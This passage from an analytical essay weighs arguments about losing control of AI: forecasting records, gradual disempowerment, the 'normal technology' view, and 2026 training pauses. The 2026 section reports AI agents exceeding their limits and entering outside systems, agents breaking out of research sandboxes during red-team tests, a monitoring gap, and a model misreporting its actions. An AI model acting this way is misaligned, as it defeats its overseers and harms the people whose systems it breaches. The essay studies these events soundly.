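| Kurzweil, 1993 | Weapons that find their own targets and combat planes without pilots, several decades into this century | Partly right so far |
| Warwick, 1997 | Robots with the brain power of cats by 2002, and more intelligent than people between 2007 and 2047 | First part wrong, second still open |
| Joy, 2000 | A breakthrough in machines that assemble objects from molecules by about 2020, and an intelligent robot possible by 2030 | First part wrong, second still open |

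The narrower forecasts did better. Kurzweil foresaw that tanks would become vulnerable to robotic weapons, and that secure communications would decide battles between those weapons. He also predicted that geography would hardly matter, which has so far been wrong. In Ukraine, hills still block drone signals, and air forces still put pilots in fighters. He expected military success to depend ultimately on people until about 2043, because they would design the weapons.

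Good was wrong about the date but right that artificial neural networks would be central. The missed date is evidence against his estimate of how hard the machine would be to build, but it has little bearing on whether people could control one. The argument that people will lose control therefore has to be tested separately.

### The argument they share

Together, these writers argue roughly that as machines outperform people at more and more tasks, those who hand the tasks over gain a competitive advantage. They argue that people then come to depend on the machines, find it hard to go back, and eventually can no longer choose the machines' goals or stop them.

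The claim about performance is the safest. Machines now outperform people at one task after another, from guiding missiles to placing components on circuit boards, although many of these advantages hold only under conditions that engineers have prepared. The argument requires only that machines be better at the tasks a society can't do without.

Competition rewards people for delegating to machines, but mostly for delegating execution rather than decisions. Jamming gave both armies in Ukraine a reason to let software finish an attack, and SpaceX could not run its satellites if people had to approve each manoeuvre. People benefit from handing over more of the decision only if they gain more than they lose from the machine's mistakes. In October 2023 one of Cruise's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise's owner,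 General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024. An army whose drone hits a petrol station in another country faces no such regulator. The pressure to delegate is therefore greatest where the people harmed have no power over those who delegate.

Dependence can grow without anyone noticing. Suppose a laboratory automates work that 100 technicians used to do, and each year a tenth of those still able to return leave the profession or lose the skill. After five years 59 could come back, and after twenty years 12 could. If the laboratory then came to distrust the machine, it would have to keep using it while it trained replacements. It could avoid this by keeping 20 technicians in practice, at a fifth of the old wage bill, but a rival that kept nobody would have lower costs.

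People sometimes make the effort to keep such a reserve. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill unnecessary. It resumed the teaching in 2015 because an enemy might jam the satellites or attack a ship's computers. Resuming was easy because the method was in textbooks and some officers still knew it. Reviving a skill that nobody had written down would be much harder.

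The weakest step in the argument is the last, which concludes that people will lose control of machines because giving them up would be too harmful. People can be unable to do without a machine and still direct it. Cities depend completely on their power grids, and cutting off the electricity for a month would kill people, but people still decide what the electricity is used for. The argument also treats "people" as a single group, when most people could lose control of important machines while others kept it. Kaczynski's passage included this as a second possibility, in which a small elite keeps control. A passenger in a robotaxi already has far less influence over its software than the company does.

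### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues tried to fill this gap in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start by asking why governments, companies and cultures serve people as well as they do. Laws and elections are part of the answer, but governments also need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. As long as institutions need people, people can bargain by striking, emigrating, refusing to fight or buying something else.

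If AI took over most of the work that institutions need from people, the institutions would lose that reason to serve them. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on work. A month-long general strike would cost it about 5% of a year's revenue. If AI did most of the work and the share fell to 6%, the same strike would cost 0.5%, and the government could wait for the strikers to give up.

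The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that earn money from AI could lobby for rules that favour it, and AI-produced media could influence what voters want. No machine has to disobey anyone for this to happen. Each step may look sensible to the person who takes it, so Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence without an obvious moment to resist.

Countries that depend on oil income are the closest comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing workers much. Several of these governments have ignored their citizens for decades. Norway's has not, and the country had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that such institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from work. But Norwegians kept their jobs and could still strike, and nobody has yet seen what happens to a democracy that needs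 hardly anyone's work.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the main case against these forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building a useful product with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow. Factories took around 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, giving lawmakers, companies and workers time to adapt.

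They also distinguish capability from power, since even an extremely capable program can't move money or open a valve unless someone gives it permission. They argue that people can control AI without outthinking it, by restricting what it can access, auditing it, and building in circuit breakers that cut it off when it exceeds a limit. InnoCube's Safety Cage works this way, disconnecting a controller that spins the satellite too fast. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. They also doubt that competition must favour reckless companies, since careless driverless-car companies have tended to fail while Waymo expanded.

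This is a strong reply to a forecast of sudden takeover. It is less effective against the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could also take decades. Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but they must notice the problem and want to solve it. Employing people as supervisors also raises the difficulties Bainbridge described. Adoption isn't slow everywhere, either. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code in little more than a year, because an AI company can change its own working methods without waiting for customers or regulators.

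Kulveit and colleagues show that one reason for institutions to serve people would weaken, but not that law, elections and property ownership would all fail along with it. The two sides could settle part of this disagreement by checking, for example, whether governments and companies respond less to people in places where AI has replaced more human work. AI has not yet replaced enough work anywhere for such a study to show much.

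### Whether developers could still stop in 2026

A narrower claim became testable in 2026, namely whether the companies that build AI could still interrupt the work when something went wrong. That summer and autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had repeatedly gone beyond the limits set for them, in some cases entering other organisations' computer systems. The companies responded with these interruptions:

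| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run |
| Anthropic, August | Training in its riskier environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
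| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date given |

No regulator or court ordered the companies to stop, and none could have prevented them from starting again. In August, OpenAI said that its safety standards had to stay ahead of the risks of testing more capable models, and that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet those standards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause.

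OpenAI published no figure for what it lost, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that meeting the new security standards caused significant costs and delays to research. Many tasks remained paused until engineers had moved them to safer systems. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, and this extra computing continues after a pause ends.

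The company also set time limits for stopping an activity. Its monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical limit, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The whole process can take up to an hour. At the average rate of the agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, one agent makes about 45 decisions in an hour, and a thousand make about 45,000. An hour is quick for an organisation, but Wiener's worry about different speeds still applies when many agents act together.

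OpenAI ended its September training pause on 1 October but barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause lasted 11 days, so it began around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident that caused it to 2 September. If that is right, OpenAI kept training for about 18 days after the incident, but the date may be a typo for 20 September.

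During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, but the company found no easy way for them to do so while hiding their activity from its monitors. It then repaired the flaws. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the fixes. People decided when to stop and restart, but they relied partly on AI to judge whether restarting was safe. OpenAI expects its models will soon do most of its security work, including defence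 against other models.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before its annual developer conference. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said safety involves a trade-off. Shelving the model did OpenAI limited harm because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* adds that more models were due soon.

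These decisions are good evidence against the claims that developers have already lost the power to stop and that competition always keeps them from stopping, since both companies interrupted profitable work while they had serious rivals. But OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, too short to show whether it would stop if that meant losing its lead. Customers also don't rely on a model that is still in training, so pausing it is much easier than withdrawing one that banks and hospitals use every day, which no company tried to do in 2026.

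### How good expert forecasts have been

Much of the disagreement about control depends on how soon AI will be able to do most human work, and surveys of experts are the usual source of dates. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research group that first questioned 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. It asked them about specific tasks as well as general intelligence, so it is possible to check some of their answers. These are the years by which the typical researcher gave even odds of success:

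| Task | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list | About 2024 | Language models did it by about 2022 |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high mark | About 2026 | Language models did it by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | About 2050 | A language model did it in 2025 |
| Fold laundry as fast as a clothes-shop worker | About 2022 | Robots were still too slow |
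| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | About 2024 | Not achieved |

The Putnam forecast was wrong by about 25 years. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human score was 90. The model could generate and check many solutions in parallel, which a student can't do, but the forecasters had not ruled out this method.

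The LEGO forecast, by contrast, was too early. Robots have since copied small structures of a few bricks, but none is publicly known to have mastered the task as the survey worded it, which covers any set. A robot has to find the right piece in a pile, turn it the right way and press it into place without breaking what it has already built. The researchers thus expected progress too late in work with words and symbols and too soon in work with hands, as Moravec's paradox would predict, so moving every date earlier would not correct their general forecasts.

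Forecasts of when machines will outperform people can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2061. It asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their forecast gave even odds by 2138. The dates are 77 years apart, although the two events are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the dates were 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and 2116.

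AI Impacts found a similar problem when it asked about disaster. In 2023 the typical researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other researchers were asked how likely this was to happen because people were unable to control AI. They typically gave 10%, even though the second outcome is one form of the first and so can't be more likely. The answers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but neither percentage is a precise estimate.

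### 2050 or the end of this decade

Forecasts from 2026 still differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the experts' median year was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 2047.

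The experts' typical even-odds date of 2050 assumes that general AI arrives this century, but the experts also typically gave a 20% chance that it won't. A forecaster who gave both answers would see only a 40% chance of general AI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their even-odds date would be later.

The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts fast AI progress, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The group expects a major change around the end of this decade. The main milestone in its forecasts is an automated coder, a system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The group expects AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work to follow fairly soon.

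The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that could replace every programmer but not a good barrister or head teacher would meet the AI Futures Project's first milestone but not the institute's definition. Both forecasts could therefore be right, with automated coding in 2029 and general AI in 2050.

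They disagree about the time between the two. The AI Futures Project expects automated coders to speed up the research that produces better AI, a modern form of Good's intelligence explosion. If bottlenecks hold that research back, the interval could last decades. The measurements at Anthropic don't show which will happen.

Neither milestone marks when people lose control. A system could meet the institute's definition and still need permission to act. The drone that reportedly picked out the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have failed every test of general intelligence, but nobody could stop it once it was on its way.
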